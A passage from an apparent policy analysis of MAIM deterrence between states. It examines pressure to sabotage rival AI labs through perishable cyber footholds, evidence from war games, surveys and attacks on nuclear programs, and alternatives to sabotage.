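Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made the best-known version of the criticism in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, within weeks of MAIM's publication. They expected that each side would watch the other's AI work with near paranoia and that no clear sign would mark the moment of danger. They warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

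In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Michael Mazarr repeats the warning and adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could block an attack altogether. Its rivals would therefore have only a limited time to strike. Mazarr also repeats the RAND group's view that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons.

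These two objections conflict unless governments overestimate how well their sabotage would work, which is quite possible. If sabotage worked only 30% of the time, the threshold in the example would be 69% even if access were about to be lost. At a success rate below 20%, the attack would never be worthwhile. A government that knew its sabotage would probably fail would therefore feel little pressure to hurry.

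Jason Ross Arnold's article for AI Frontiers describes a government that has signs of a rival's breakthrough but no proof. It can wait for clearer information or attack in the belief that retaliation would be less bad than permanent domination. He then describes a "preemptive spiral" in which each side expects to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, and so concludes that it must attack first. Each knows that the other is reasoning this way, which increases the pressure to attack.

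This resembles Schelling's burglar problem, except that attacking a rival's lab doesn't stop the rival's hackers from attacking in return, and it gives them a new reason to. Striking first could still limit retaliation in two ways. First, a government that is about to strike would probably lock down its own labs beforehand, so its opponent may expect to lose access as soon as the fighting starts. Mutual fear then raises *h*. Second, the leading labs now have the best AI for finding software flaws, so disabling a lab might weaken its government's ability to retaliate. Arnold's spiral becomes more plausible as governments come to depend on those models.

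### Secure retaliation

Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of the nuclear peace. Neither superpower could disarm the other, so neither gained by attacking first. Under MAIM, by contrast, readiness to attack first is supposed to keep everyone safe.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the contrast in a formula. A nuclear first strike pays only if its prize is larger than

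(upfront cost + chance that it fails to disarm × damage from retaliation) / chance that it disarms.

If an attacker loses 5 by launching a strike and another 100 if the enemy retaliates, a strike that is 90% sure to disarm the enemy is worthwhile only if the prize is above about 17. If the strike is only 10% sure to succeed, the prize must be above 950. A state that can reliably retaliate can therefore wait safely. The paper argues that in a race to build AGI, by contrast, a state that waits may lose everything if the leader succeeds and keeps control, and shares in the ruin if the leader loses control. The paper models racing rather than sabotage, but it explains why a state that is behind might feel unable to wait.

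The strength of this pressure depends on *D*. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes an essay in which Fearon himself doubts that AGI would end nuclear deterrence. He argues that a disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test beforehand. The defender could add decoys, hide more weapons or cut its systems off from outside networks. Even a much richer and better-armed rival could not safely invade a nuclear power, and its threats would have limited force. If Fearon is right, falling behind in AI would be bad but survivable. With *D* at 40 instead of 100, the threshold in the example stays at 85% or higher even when the chance of losing access is 90%.

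Fearon still sees some danger from reciprocal fear in an intense crisis. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. He adds that China's leaders might not want to stop an American project at all. They might be content to follow closely and put the technology to better use, and then they would spy but not sabotage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank paper, argues that the size of the gap in capabilities matters, not which country crosses some threshold a week earlier. A government that expects to stay close behind has little reason to risk an early attack.

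### What a lost foothold costs

Defenders of standing access can answer that losing a foothold is much less serious than losing a nuclear arsenal, because the state keeps its armed forces, its other ways of hurting the rival, and the chance to break in again. Suppose success is worth 100 to the state, and it could still attack openly, with a 75% chance of success and losses of 50 either way. The open attack would be worth 25, compared with 40 for covert sabotage, so losing the foothold would leave the state only 15 worse off.

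They can also point out that an intruder who sabotages a target usually can no longer spy on it, so a government that relies on its access for intelligence will hesitate to use it for sabotage. The table below includes both replies, along with changes to the stakes and the downsides of an attack. Each figure is how sure the government must be that the project is decisive to justify attacking now.

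| Change to the example | 10% chance of losing access | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 83% | 50% | 36% |
| An open attack worth 25 remains possible | 93% | 73% | 60% |
| The foothold is also worth 20 as a source of intelligence | 90% | 60% | 38% |
| A decisive project costs 40, not 100 | 98% | 91% | 85% |
| Sabotage costs 5, not 20 | 48% | 15% | 9% |

The fallback helps a good deal at every level of risk, but only for a government that would use it. Many leaders who would approve a covert cyberattack would refuse to bomb a data center.

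A government that values the intelligence its access provides has a reason not to use that access for sabotage, but this restrains it mainly while the access is secure, when there is little pressure to strike anyway. If the government is about to lose the access, this consideration has little effect on its decision, because it will lose the source whether it strikes or not.

The last row is awkward for MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, favors cyberattacks partly because they are less dangerous than missiles. But a less dangerous attack has a lower *C*, which makes it worth launching on weaker evidence. Mueller notes that some ways of attacking AI would cost very little, and that an attacker with little to lose may try even when its chances are poor.

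*Against racing to AGI* considers missiles on their own a dangerously unstable basis for deterrence, and a missile strike would certainly do far more harm than a cyberattack. In this model, however, a government relying on missiles could wait until it was nearly certain before attacking, because a strike would have such serious consequences and a data center is hard to hide. A cyber option therefore probably makes an attack less destructive but more likely, and it is hard to say which effect matters more.

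Spare footholds are the most direct remedy for perishable access. Suppose each foothold has a 50% chance of closing before the truth arrives:

| Arrangement | Chance of losing all access | How sure the government must be |
|---|---|---|
| One foothold | 50% | 50% |
| Three independent footholds | 12.5% | 80% |
| Three footholds, where finding one exposes the others | 87.5% | 36% |

A government with three independent footholds in a lab has much less reason to use them early than a government with only one. If the three are linked, it has more reason to act early than it would with a single foothold, because the lab has three chances to start an investigation that ends all of them. The government may not know that its footholds are linked. It may treat them as independent for years, until the lab finds one and the government's analysts realize that the others share a tool or a server with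 it. The government would then suddenly be under pressure to use the remaining footholds before it loses them.

### Whether the race is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that sudden breakthroughs could lead states to escalate early or mistakenly, but they again blame the race rather than MAIM. Without MAIM's escalation ladders and talks, they say, states would preempt one another in an unstructured way.

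They are right that the window for acting is closing. The pressure comes from the speed of the rival's project and from what the rival could do with the result, and a government would feel it even if nobody had proposed MAIM. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also traces the danger to an all-out race driven by belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage. Verification would help because better information lets a government wait with less risk.

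The argument doesn't work for access that can be lost. A government with no foothold in a rival's lab can't lose one, so a rumored security sweep gives it no reason to strike. The pressure to strike comes from choosing to rely for sabotage on secret access that the other side can remove at any time. States will probably plant footholds anyway, at least for spying, as Hendrycks and Khoja could reply. But a government still chooses whether its plan for stopping a rival depends on those footholds, and MAIM encourages that dependence.

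Talks about escalation ladders would do little to relieve this pressure. Even if two governments agreed on which acts justify sabotage, one could see that it was about to lose its access while it was only half sure that the other had committed such an act.

### How much warning there may be

If a recursion takes months to years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expected in September 2025, *w* is small. The newest forecasts make that timeline less safe to assume.

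The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply revised its expectations on November 10, 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, which is close to MAIM's red line. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%, so in many of the futures they consider likely, this happens less than a year after the superhuman AI researcher arrives. In one simple model they cite, reaching superintelligence takes about a year, provided that better software alone can sustain the acceleration.

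The forecasters' main evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They estimated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The forecasters are specialists who closely follow the leading labs, most of which are in their own country. A foreign intelligence service could be just as surprised, and it would have to decide whether to attack.

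Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence on the automation of AI research doesn't show how quickly superhuman AI researchers would lead to AI that beats experts at everything else. That step might need data from the outside world, which would take time to collect. This interval matters most to a would-be saboteur, and the evidence on it is poor. By contrast, the researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

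These views differ enough to change what a government should do. Suppose it needs four months to confirm that a recursion is under way. It might put *w* at 5% if it expects to have at least a year before the project can no longer be stopped, and at 50% if it expects to have five months. With a 10% chance of losing access in either case, the thresholds are 78% and 48%. A government that was 60% sure would wait if it believed the slower forecast and strike if it believed the faster one.

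A faster recursion also makes lost access harder to recover. If a foothold closes two months into a recursion, a service that needs six months to get back in has time to do so if the recursion lasts a year, but not if it lasts five months. Fast intelligence eases the pressure to use access early, because the foothold is less likely to close before the government learns the truth. A foothold that lasts 12 months on average and may fail at any time has about an 8% chance of closing within one month and a 39% chance of closing within six. The thresholds are 86% for a government that can learn the truth in a month and 56% for one that needs half a year.

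Some evidence suggests that people respond to how much time they think they have. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which players advised the American government about the development of AGI, and their advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Carrying it out would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, where somebody might notice weak evidence.

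### A war game with a perishable exploit

The best experimental evidence on first-use pressure comes from a war game about nuclear weapons, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). The game had 580 players in 115 teams, in several countries and online. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the milder scenario, the neighbor stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the severe one, it invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

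The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. The first group had a cyber exploit that could stop the neighbor from launching nuclear weapons, the second learned that the neighbor had the same exploit against them, the third had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and the fourth had neither. The briefing said the exploit would very probably work but that it was unclear how long the access would last, so players with the exploit held something very like standing access.

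Among teams with the exploit and no vulnerability, 45% used it in the milder scenario and 82% in the severe one. More than 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the severe scenario. Players most often said they used it to limit the neighbor's ability to launch a nuclear attack, and many thought it less escalatory than other options. In the severe scenario, 19 teams planned to combine the exploit with physical attacks on the neighbor's nuclear forces, while only four planned such attacks without it.

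No team gave fear of the neighbor's exploit as a reason in its plan to use nuclear weapons, and no team without an exploit of its own used them. In the severe scenario, 21% of teams that had an exploit but were not vulnerable to one used nuclear weapons, compared with 11% of teams that had an exploit and were also vulnerable. Many players on vulnerable teams said that being vulnerable made them more cautious. But some of these teams gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch, or handed the decision to machines. One told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbor attacked only the command system.

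These results count against a simple version of Arnold's spiral, since vulnerable teams didn't rush to strike first with nuclear weapons. But part of their restraint won't carry over to AI. Some players held back because they doubted their own weapons would still work, whereas a government with intruders in its AI labs could still sabotage someone else's.

Teams with both the exploit and the vulnerability are the closest match to MAIM, where each side can get into the other's labs. In the milder scenario, they used the exploit about half as often as teams that had only the exploit. In the severe scenario, 92% used it, ten points more than the exploit-only teams. That difference amounts to only two or three teams and may be chance, but mutual vulnerability clearly didn't stop them. Several said they acted because they were vulnerable themselves.

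The game can't show how much the threat of losing access influenced the players, because every exploit came with the same uncertainty about how long it would last. A better test would be to tell some teams that their access was secure and others that the neighbor had scheduled a security sweep. The designers made the exploit unrealistically powerful, and no opponent responded to the players' moves. The players also faced a neighbor that had already invaded, which is a much clearer danger than a research project that might succeed next year.

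The players' confidence probably carries over. They trusted the exploit and discounted the vulnerability, although the two briefings described them in almost the same uncertain terms. In the decision model, a government with a 50% chance of losing access should strike once it is 67% certain if its sabotage works 40% of the time. If it wrongly thinks the sabotage works 80% of the time, it will strike once it is 40% certain.

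A government that worries about losing its access might also delegate the decision to attack, letting its operators act as soon as they see that the lab is close to discovering them, without waiting for approval from senior officials. This would reduce the risk of losing the access before it could be used, but it would exclude the officials best placed to judge whether the project was worth attacking.

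## What cases, surveys and war games show about escalation

A government that discovers sabotage in its leading AI lab might quietly repair the damage, hack the saboteur's labs in return, or go to war. MAIM is much safer if governments usually choose quiet repair. No government is known to have sabotaged a rival's superintelligence project, so the evidence comes from surveys, war games, other cyberattacks and attacks on nuclear programs. Victims of cyberattacks have mostly shown restraint. Attacks on nuclear programs seldom led straight to war either, but several of the targets then worked harder and in greater secrecy.

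### How states have responded to hacking

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness compiled publicly known cyber incidents between rival states, meaning pairs with a history of hostility. They found about 110 incidents between 2001 and 2011, involving only 20 of 126 pairs. Most did little damage, and none started a war. A later version of the dataset includes 272 operations between 2000 and 2016 and shows similar restraint.

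If 272 similar and independent operations produced no wars, the risk of war from each was probably below about 1.1%. At any higher risk, so long a run without a war would happen less than 5% of the time. But most of these operations were spying or minor disruption. If only five of them resembled an attack on a state's most valuable project, the same calculation would rule out only risks above about 45% for such attacks.

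Even a small risk would add up, because a saboteur who can only delay a project has to attack it repeatedly. Ten attacks with a 1% risk of war each would carry a combined risk of about 10%, and ten with a 5% risk would carry one of about 40%. (Both risks are invented.)

The record also mainly covers attacks that governments had judged safe, since they presumably avoid the operations most likely to start a war. Under MAIM, they would need to attack because the stakes were high, even if they expected a dangerous response.

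Practitioners and academics long assumed that cyber operations risked dangerous escalation. Erica Lonergan, a scholar of cyber conflict, said in a discussion published by the Atlantic Council, a think tank, that this consensus had only recently begun to shift, largely because of war games, statistics and surveys. Beckerman went further in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* in 2022, arguing that scholars should treat escalation from a "cyber security dilemma" as highly unlikely.

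Cyberattacks can take the place of military force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off airstrikes and approved a cyberattack instead, and no war followed. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019) cites the episode, which two cyber researchers described at the time as a sign that hacking could help manage a crisis. A month earlier, Israel had responded to hacking with force, bombing a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and airstrikes.

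*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) argues that the effect of cyber operations depends on the political situation. In calm periods, governments can use them to compete and retaliate without killing anyone, although an operation may occasionally set off a crisis. When governments already expect war, they are willing to use far more damaging attacks, and the advantage of surprise tempts them to attack early. Most of the incident data comes from calm periods, but a maiming attack would come when a government thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

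### Why victims hold back

Erica and Shawn Lonergan's *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* explains why cyber operations are poor tools of escalation. A victim that wants to hit back may not have access to a suitable target at the time. The effects of an attack are uncertain and often limited, so they seldom justify a military response. Secrecy gives both sides time to calm down, because a government that can plausibly ignore an attack is under less pressure to answer it. Hackers who attack a system may also lose the intelligence they were collecting from it.

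MAIM would weaken several of these restraints. If both sides keep standing access, the victim has a means of retaliation ready. An attack that achieved what MAIM requires would do more than limited damage. Secrecy would still help prevent escalation after covert sabotage, but not if the saboteur claimed responsibility to send a message. The wish to keep collecting intelligence would restrain the saboteur for most of the race, but much less once the rival's project seemed about to succeed.

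The Lonergans make an exception for operations that could affect nuclear forces, especially nuclear command and early-warning systems, where an intrusion could look like preparation for a first strike. As far as anyone outside government knows, no AI lab is part of those systems today. If a military came to rely on a lab's models or data centers for command or warning, sabotaging the lab could fall under the same exception.

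In a March 2025 article for War on the Rocks, Jason Healey and a co-author accept that skeptics accurately explain why cyber conflict has not yet led to conventional war. But that explanation may not hold if the technology changes. Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) argues that cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects, mainly because they require so many experts. He expects AI agents to ease that constraint. If he is right, the older data comes from a period when even ambitious governments could do only modest damage, and victims may have shown restraint because the damage was small.

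### What the public would support

Survey experiments can compare attacks that differ in only one respect. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans about a hypothetical attack on a US power plant. Their nine scenarios, described in Schneider's *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2018), combined three means of attack (cyber, conventional and nuclear) with three outcomes (economic damage, deaths and nuclear fallout). This let the researchers separate reactions to the weapon from reactions to the damage.

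Kreps and Schneider found that survey respondents were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional attack with the same effects. They call this gap a firebreak, after the cleared strip of land that stops a forest fire from spreading. Their results suggest that ruining a data center through its computers would create less support for retaliating with force than bombing it, even if the damage were the same.

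Kreps and Das (2017) found, however, that Americans were far more likely to support airstrikes after a cyberattack that killed Americans than after one that did only economic damage. Agreement between the political parties on who was responsible raised support less than deaths did, but for a wider range of responses. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) describes another survey, which found that support for harsher retaliation rose gradually with the severity of the attack, with "no bright line" between severe and less severe attacks. This suggests that a saboteur could not count on a safe level of damage. Attacks on a data center's power supply are also much riskier than attacks on its software, since a blackout can kill people.

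Hedgecock and Sukin doubt that the type of weapon matters so much. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, they argue that covertness has the largest effect on whether an attack leads to escalation, focusing on how certain the victim is about who attacked and how long it takes to find out. Cyberattacks may therefore seem less provocative partly because victims often learn late, or never, who carried them out.

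This disagreement matters for MAIM because if hacking itself dampens anger, a government could admit to disabling a lab and still expect a mild response, but if doubt about the attacker dampens it, admitting the attack would be dangerous. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) reports that states are generally thought to use deniability to limit how far others hold them accountable. Deniability would be hard to maintain under MAIM, because a government that had publicly threatened to sabotage a recursion would be the obvious suspect when one failed.

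Public opinion may also give a victim's leaders an easy way to respond. *Cyber conflict & domestic audience costs* (2026) finds that people regard even brief, inconsequential cyberattacks as forceful enough to satisfy a leader's threat to use force. After sabotage, a president could therefore avoid looking weak by ordering a minor cyberattack in return. But a saboteur could also satisfy its own public with an attack that did nothing to stop the rival.

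Nearly all these surveys asked Americans about attacks on familiar targets such as power plants. Voters might never hear about covert sabotage of an AI lab, and officials who had read secret assessments of the lab's project might be much more alarmed than the public.

### What players did in war games

War games come somewhat closer to the decisions officials would face. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons in a Crisis* compares six games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016. Each had 150 to 200 players, drawn from government experts and senior leaders. They could use any instrument of national power to resolve a crisis, and the adversary and the intensity of the crisis varied from game to game.

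In five of the six games, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had already caused destruction. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyberattack, and some feared that hacking could lead to nuclear war. In all six games, the American side declined to respond to large cyberattacks by its adversaries, even though the organizers told players who was responsible, and even when the effects on allied countries were as severe as those of a nuclear weapon. One player said cyber was "different psychologically".

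Schneider offers several explanations. Americans may have thought they had better options, given their economic and military strength. They may have applied the taboo against nuclear weapons to cyberattacks. Or a virtual attack may not provoke the fear and anger that a physical one does. The last explanation is the most encouraging for MAIM, because it would probably apply in other countries too. The first would be much less reassuring, because a state facing a rival's superintelligence would expect to lose the strength that gave it those options.

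The exception was the sixth game, where the leader of the American team was unusually willing to take risks. He launched cyberattacks on civilian and military targets early, then a large conventional offensive. Six games are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but this one shows how much can depend on a single leader.

By contrast, in the nuclear war game by Schneider and colleagues, most teams that had an exploit against nuclear launches used it in the severe scenario. A government carrying out MAIM's attacks could hope for a similarly decisive effect. The Naval War College games may therefore be a better guide to how a victim would respond than to whether a government would attack.

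Players may also misunderstand an attack that the other side intends as a message. Schneider's 2018 presentation reports no evidence from war games that cyber operations work as signals. One reason is that players struggle to connect an attack with its effects. There is therefore little experimental support for Hendrycks and Khoja's suggestion that early, limited sabotage could show a rival where the red line is.

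Rivals can also misread gestures of restraint. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If experienced players can misread that, they could easily misread a government that disabled only half of a rival's training cluster to show moderation.

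In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, ran a war game in which an AI system played Beijing in a crisis over Taiwan and members of Congress had to weigh responses to simulated cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the attacker's plan depended less on permanent damage than on the time China would gain while the United States restored its ports. Even a three-day delay could be valuable, because American leaders would have to work out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking. A maiming attack also aims to gain time, and its victim would have to consider the same three possibilities.

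All these games are limited as evidence. An Atlantic Council article on designing cyber war games points out that cyberspace changes quickly and that knowledge of it is split among specialists. This makes it hard to recruit suitable players, build realistic scenarios and tell players accurately what an attack would do. A game about sabotaging an AI lab would also need specialists who understand how labs train models.

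### Declared nuclear policy

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a victim could deter sabotage by threatening in advance to respond severely. They write that the first Trump administration, in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They suggest that China's leaders might then choose to risk American domination through superintelligence rather than nuclear war.

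The review's wording was less explicit. It said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on American or allied civilians, infrastructure or nuclear forces. The passage did not mention cyberattacks, but it could cover one that did enough damage. The Biden administration's 2022 review said the fundamental role of nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack, but it also kept the option of using them in response to a narrow range of other very serious attacks. Neither review said whether an attack on an AI lab would count.

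Nuclear retaliation for sabotage that ruined a training run but killed nobody would be grossly disproportionate, and Chinese planners could reasonably doubt that any president would order it. They would have less reason to doubt it if the attack cut off electricity to a large part of Virginia. The nuclear threat is therefore credible mainly against the more destructive kinds of sabotage, which are also the most likely to stop a project for long.

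This ambiguity creates a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja, who cite it as proof that deterrence can work without precise red lines. If they are right, it should also discourage China from crippling an American AI project. The United States has less to fear, on paper, from sabotaging a Chinese one, because China says it will never use nuclear weapons first. The two countries' declared policies therefore protect American labs better than Chinese labs, which makes them a poor basis for mutual deterrence.

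States do not always carry out such threats, however. Russia's doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks facilities that its nuclear forces depend on. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged strategic bombers at several Russian bases. Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones, as it had throughout the war. The attack shows that a nuclear-armed state may tolerate the loss of strategically important equipment, but it is weaker evidence of how a state would act if it thought it was about to lose its whole ability to defend itself.

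### What happened after attacks on nuclear programs

Like superintelligence projects, nuclear programs can make rivals fear what they will produce, and rivals have attacked them for that reason. In the most studied attack, on June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Iraq, which was at war with Iran, did not strike back. The United Nations Security Council condemned the raid with American support.

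Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) gives a less favorable account of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor than the raid's supporters, who credit it with keeping Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb. Before the raid, Iraq's nuclear effort had been drifting, without a firm commitment to build a weapon. Afterward, Saddam began a secret program to enrich uranium. The political scientist Dan Reiter reports that the Iraqi effort grew from about 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

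Foreign intelligence services missed much of this program, and inspectors learned its size only after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq still had no bomb by then, so the raid may have gained time by closing the plutonium route. But it also made Iraq more determined and its program harder to see. Sabotage of an AI lab could have the same result, since the saboteur would probably lose its access to the lab. It would then know less about the project at a time when its rival had more reason to speed it up.

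Iran reacted to sabotage in a similar way. After an explosion at Natanz in July 2020 destroyed a workshop for assembling centrifuges, Iran said it would build a replacement inside nearby mountains. In April 2021, another act of sabotage, widely attributed to Israel, cut the plant's power. Within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, closer to weapons grade than it had gone before. Iran may have wanted a stronger position in the negotiations then under way, but the sabotage at least gave it a reason to enrich to that level openly.

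Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in September 2007 is the best example of an attack that worked. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the strike for more than a decade, and its leaders had hoped that silence would let President Bashar al-Assad avoid retaliating. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and, as far as anyone knows, never rebuilt it. The case fits Hedgecock and Sukin's emphasis on covertness, but Syria was also weak and had relied on North Korean help that it could not easily replace. The United States and China are far more able to rebuild.

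| Attack | Known response | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq's reactor, 1981 | No military retaliation | Began a larger, secret program |
| Israel on Syria's reactor, 2007 | No military retaliation | Is not known to have rebuilt it |
| Stuxnet on Iran, exposed in 2010 | Suspected cyberattacks on American banks and Saudi Aramco | Kept enriching uranium |
| Sabotage of power at Natanz, 2021 | No open military retaliation | Enriched uranium to 60% |
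| Israel and the United States on Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 | Missiles fired at Israel and at an American base in Qatar | Suspended cooperation with international inspectors |

After Stuxnet, American officials blamed Iran for cyberattacks that disrupted the websites of dozens of banks and, in 2012, wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Iran had other grievances at the time, including sanctions and an attack on its oil industry, so Stuxnet may not have been the main cause.

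The most recent case, the 2025 strikes on Iran, is the least encouraging. Iran gave warning of its missile attack on the base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped within days. But inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and by March 2026 the United States was again at war with Iran. The strikes did not lead immediately to all-out war, but they left the dispute unsettled, and a study that covered only the month after them would have missed the second war.

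In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann found that some attacks on nuclear programs had delayed them while others had achieved little. Their statistical study of the years 1941 to 2000 found that states were most likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, the programs of countries they had already fought, countries whose interests differed sharply from their own, and highly autocratic countries. That fits MAIM's view that fear of a rival drives preventive attacks. But the study covered programs in states without nuclear weapons, so it can't show how a nuclear-armed state would respond to an attack.

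The closest parallel between great powers is the American decision not to attack China's nuclear program. In 1963 and 1964, the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered sabotaging or bombing China's nuclear facilities before its first test, but decided against it. China tested a bomb in October 1964. The United States held back even though its officials greatly feared a nuclear China and it was far stronger than China at the time. This counts against the prediction that a great power will act whenever a rival's project seems threatening enough.

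### Attacks on data centers

The drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 are the nearest physical precedent for a maiming attack. The United States was already attacking Iran, so nobody can separate its response to the data center strikes from its response to everything else. The strikes do make attacks on data centers less unthinkable. Wildeford and Delaney think states regard AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable, and that this attitude would have to change for MAIM to work.

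It may be changing only for wartime. The Gulf strikes are very weak evidence of how a nuclear power would respond to a peacetime strike on its own territory.

### Games and models about AI itself

Games about AI races are directly relevant, although nobody knows how realistic they are. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one in which teams play governments and technology companies. The game's developers found that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to keep the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. They also said this concern had been growing over time. The behavior fits MAIM's prediction that rivals will intervene. But in the games where players resorted to military action, the threat of milder sabotage had not kept the race under control.

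In RAND exercises by Predd and colleagues, players responded very differently to the same facts. In six runs of one scenario, players learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months, and then that an American company said it had already reached it and wanted government support. Players who worried mostly about falling behind China recommended countering its progress or speeding up American AI. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. A rival trying to predict the American response would have to guess which group the president would listen to.

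*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts its game-theoretic analysis with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both cooperated. In an invented version, each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Both countries therefore choose sabotage and get 1 each instead of 3.

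Root's more elaborate versions of the model add powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition more unstable. Repeated rounds have this effect even though they often help players cooperate by letting them punish cheaters later. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of AI. The model supports MAIM's prediction that states would want to sabotage one another. But in the basic version both sides carry out sabotage, rather than holding back for fear of it as they would in MAIM's ideal outcome.

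A better experiment would measure whether threats of sabotage change what players do. In Tantalus, a cyber deterrence game that its designers described in War on the Rocks, players choose an action and then receive any threats from other players. If they can then reconsider, researchers can see which threats work. A version about AI could let teams start recursive self-improvement, show them a vague threat, a detailed one or none, and record how often they stopped. It could also test how teams responded when the sabotage went ahead.

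### The evidence for each rung

The evidence becomes thinner toward the top of the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe:

| Rung | What usually followed in the closest cases | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Protests, sanctions, expulsions or nothing | Few victims thought that their survival was at stake |
| Covert sabotage | Continued or greater effort, sometimes with cyber retaliation | The targets had no nuclear weapons |
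| Overt cyberattack | Restraint in most surveys and games, unless people died | No known attack has crippled a great power's most valued project |
| Physical strike | Anything from silence to missile attacks | No peacetime strike on a nuclear power's AI lab |
| Wider hostilities | No close case | Nearly everything |

Espionage is the only rung of the escalation ladder with many real cases involving the great powers. The record on covert sabotage suggests that a saboteur should worry less about immediate war than about the rival continuing its project in secret. The evidence on overt cyberattacks comes mostly from Americans answering hypothetical questions, and nobody has comparable results for China's leaders.

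The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* warns policymakers against expecting cyber operations to calm a confrontation with China. When it was published, there had been no experience of using them in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, and it found no research to justify confidence that they would not escalate one. The brief conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 came closer to such a case. Pakistani media reported during the conflict that a cyberattack had shut down 70% of India's power grid, but India denied this.

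## Choosing between standing access and other postures

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence project has alternatives to planning sabotage through hidden access. It can watch without interfering, negotiate inspections, threaten to act by other means, or prepare to live with the project's success. Most of these alternatives avoid some of the problems of standing access but do less to stop a project that is about to succeed.

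### Spying without sabotage

The smallest change would be to keep the footholds and renounce sabotage. Mazarr comes close to proposing this. He wants the United States to formally promise not to preempt China's AI progress, but also to learn as much as it can about Chinese AI programs. Some of that knowledge would probably have to come from inside the labs.

A government that has really ruled out sabotage is under no pressure to use its access early, because it loses only a source of information when a lab closes a foothold. But the government will find it hard to convince its rival that it has ruled out sabotage, as with any promise from an intruder.

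Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why such promises are weak when AI may change the balance of power. They study an American promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, but the two main problems they identify also apply to a pledge not to sabotage. The first, the power shift problem, is that a promise made while the stakes are modest has to hold when breaking it would bring enormous gains. A state could easily keep a pledge not to sabotage until a rival began an intelligence recursion, which is exactly when the state would most want to break it. The second, the type shift problem, is that leaders change, and so do their aims. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit.

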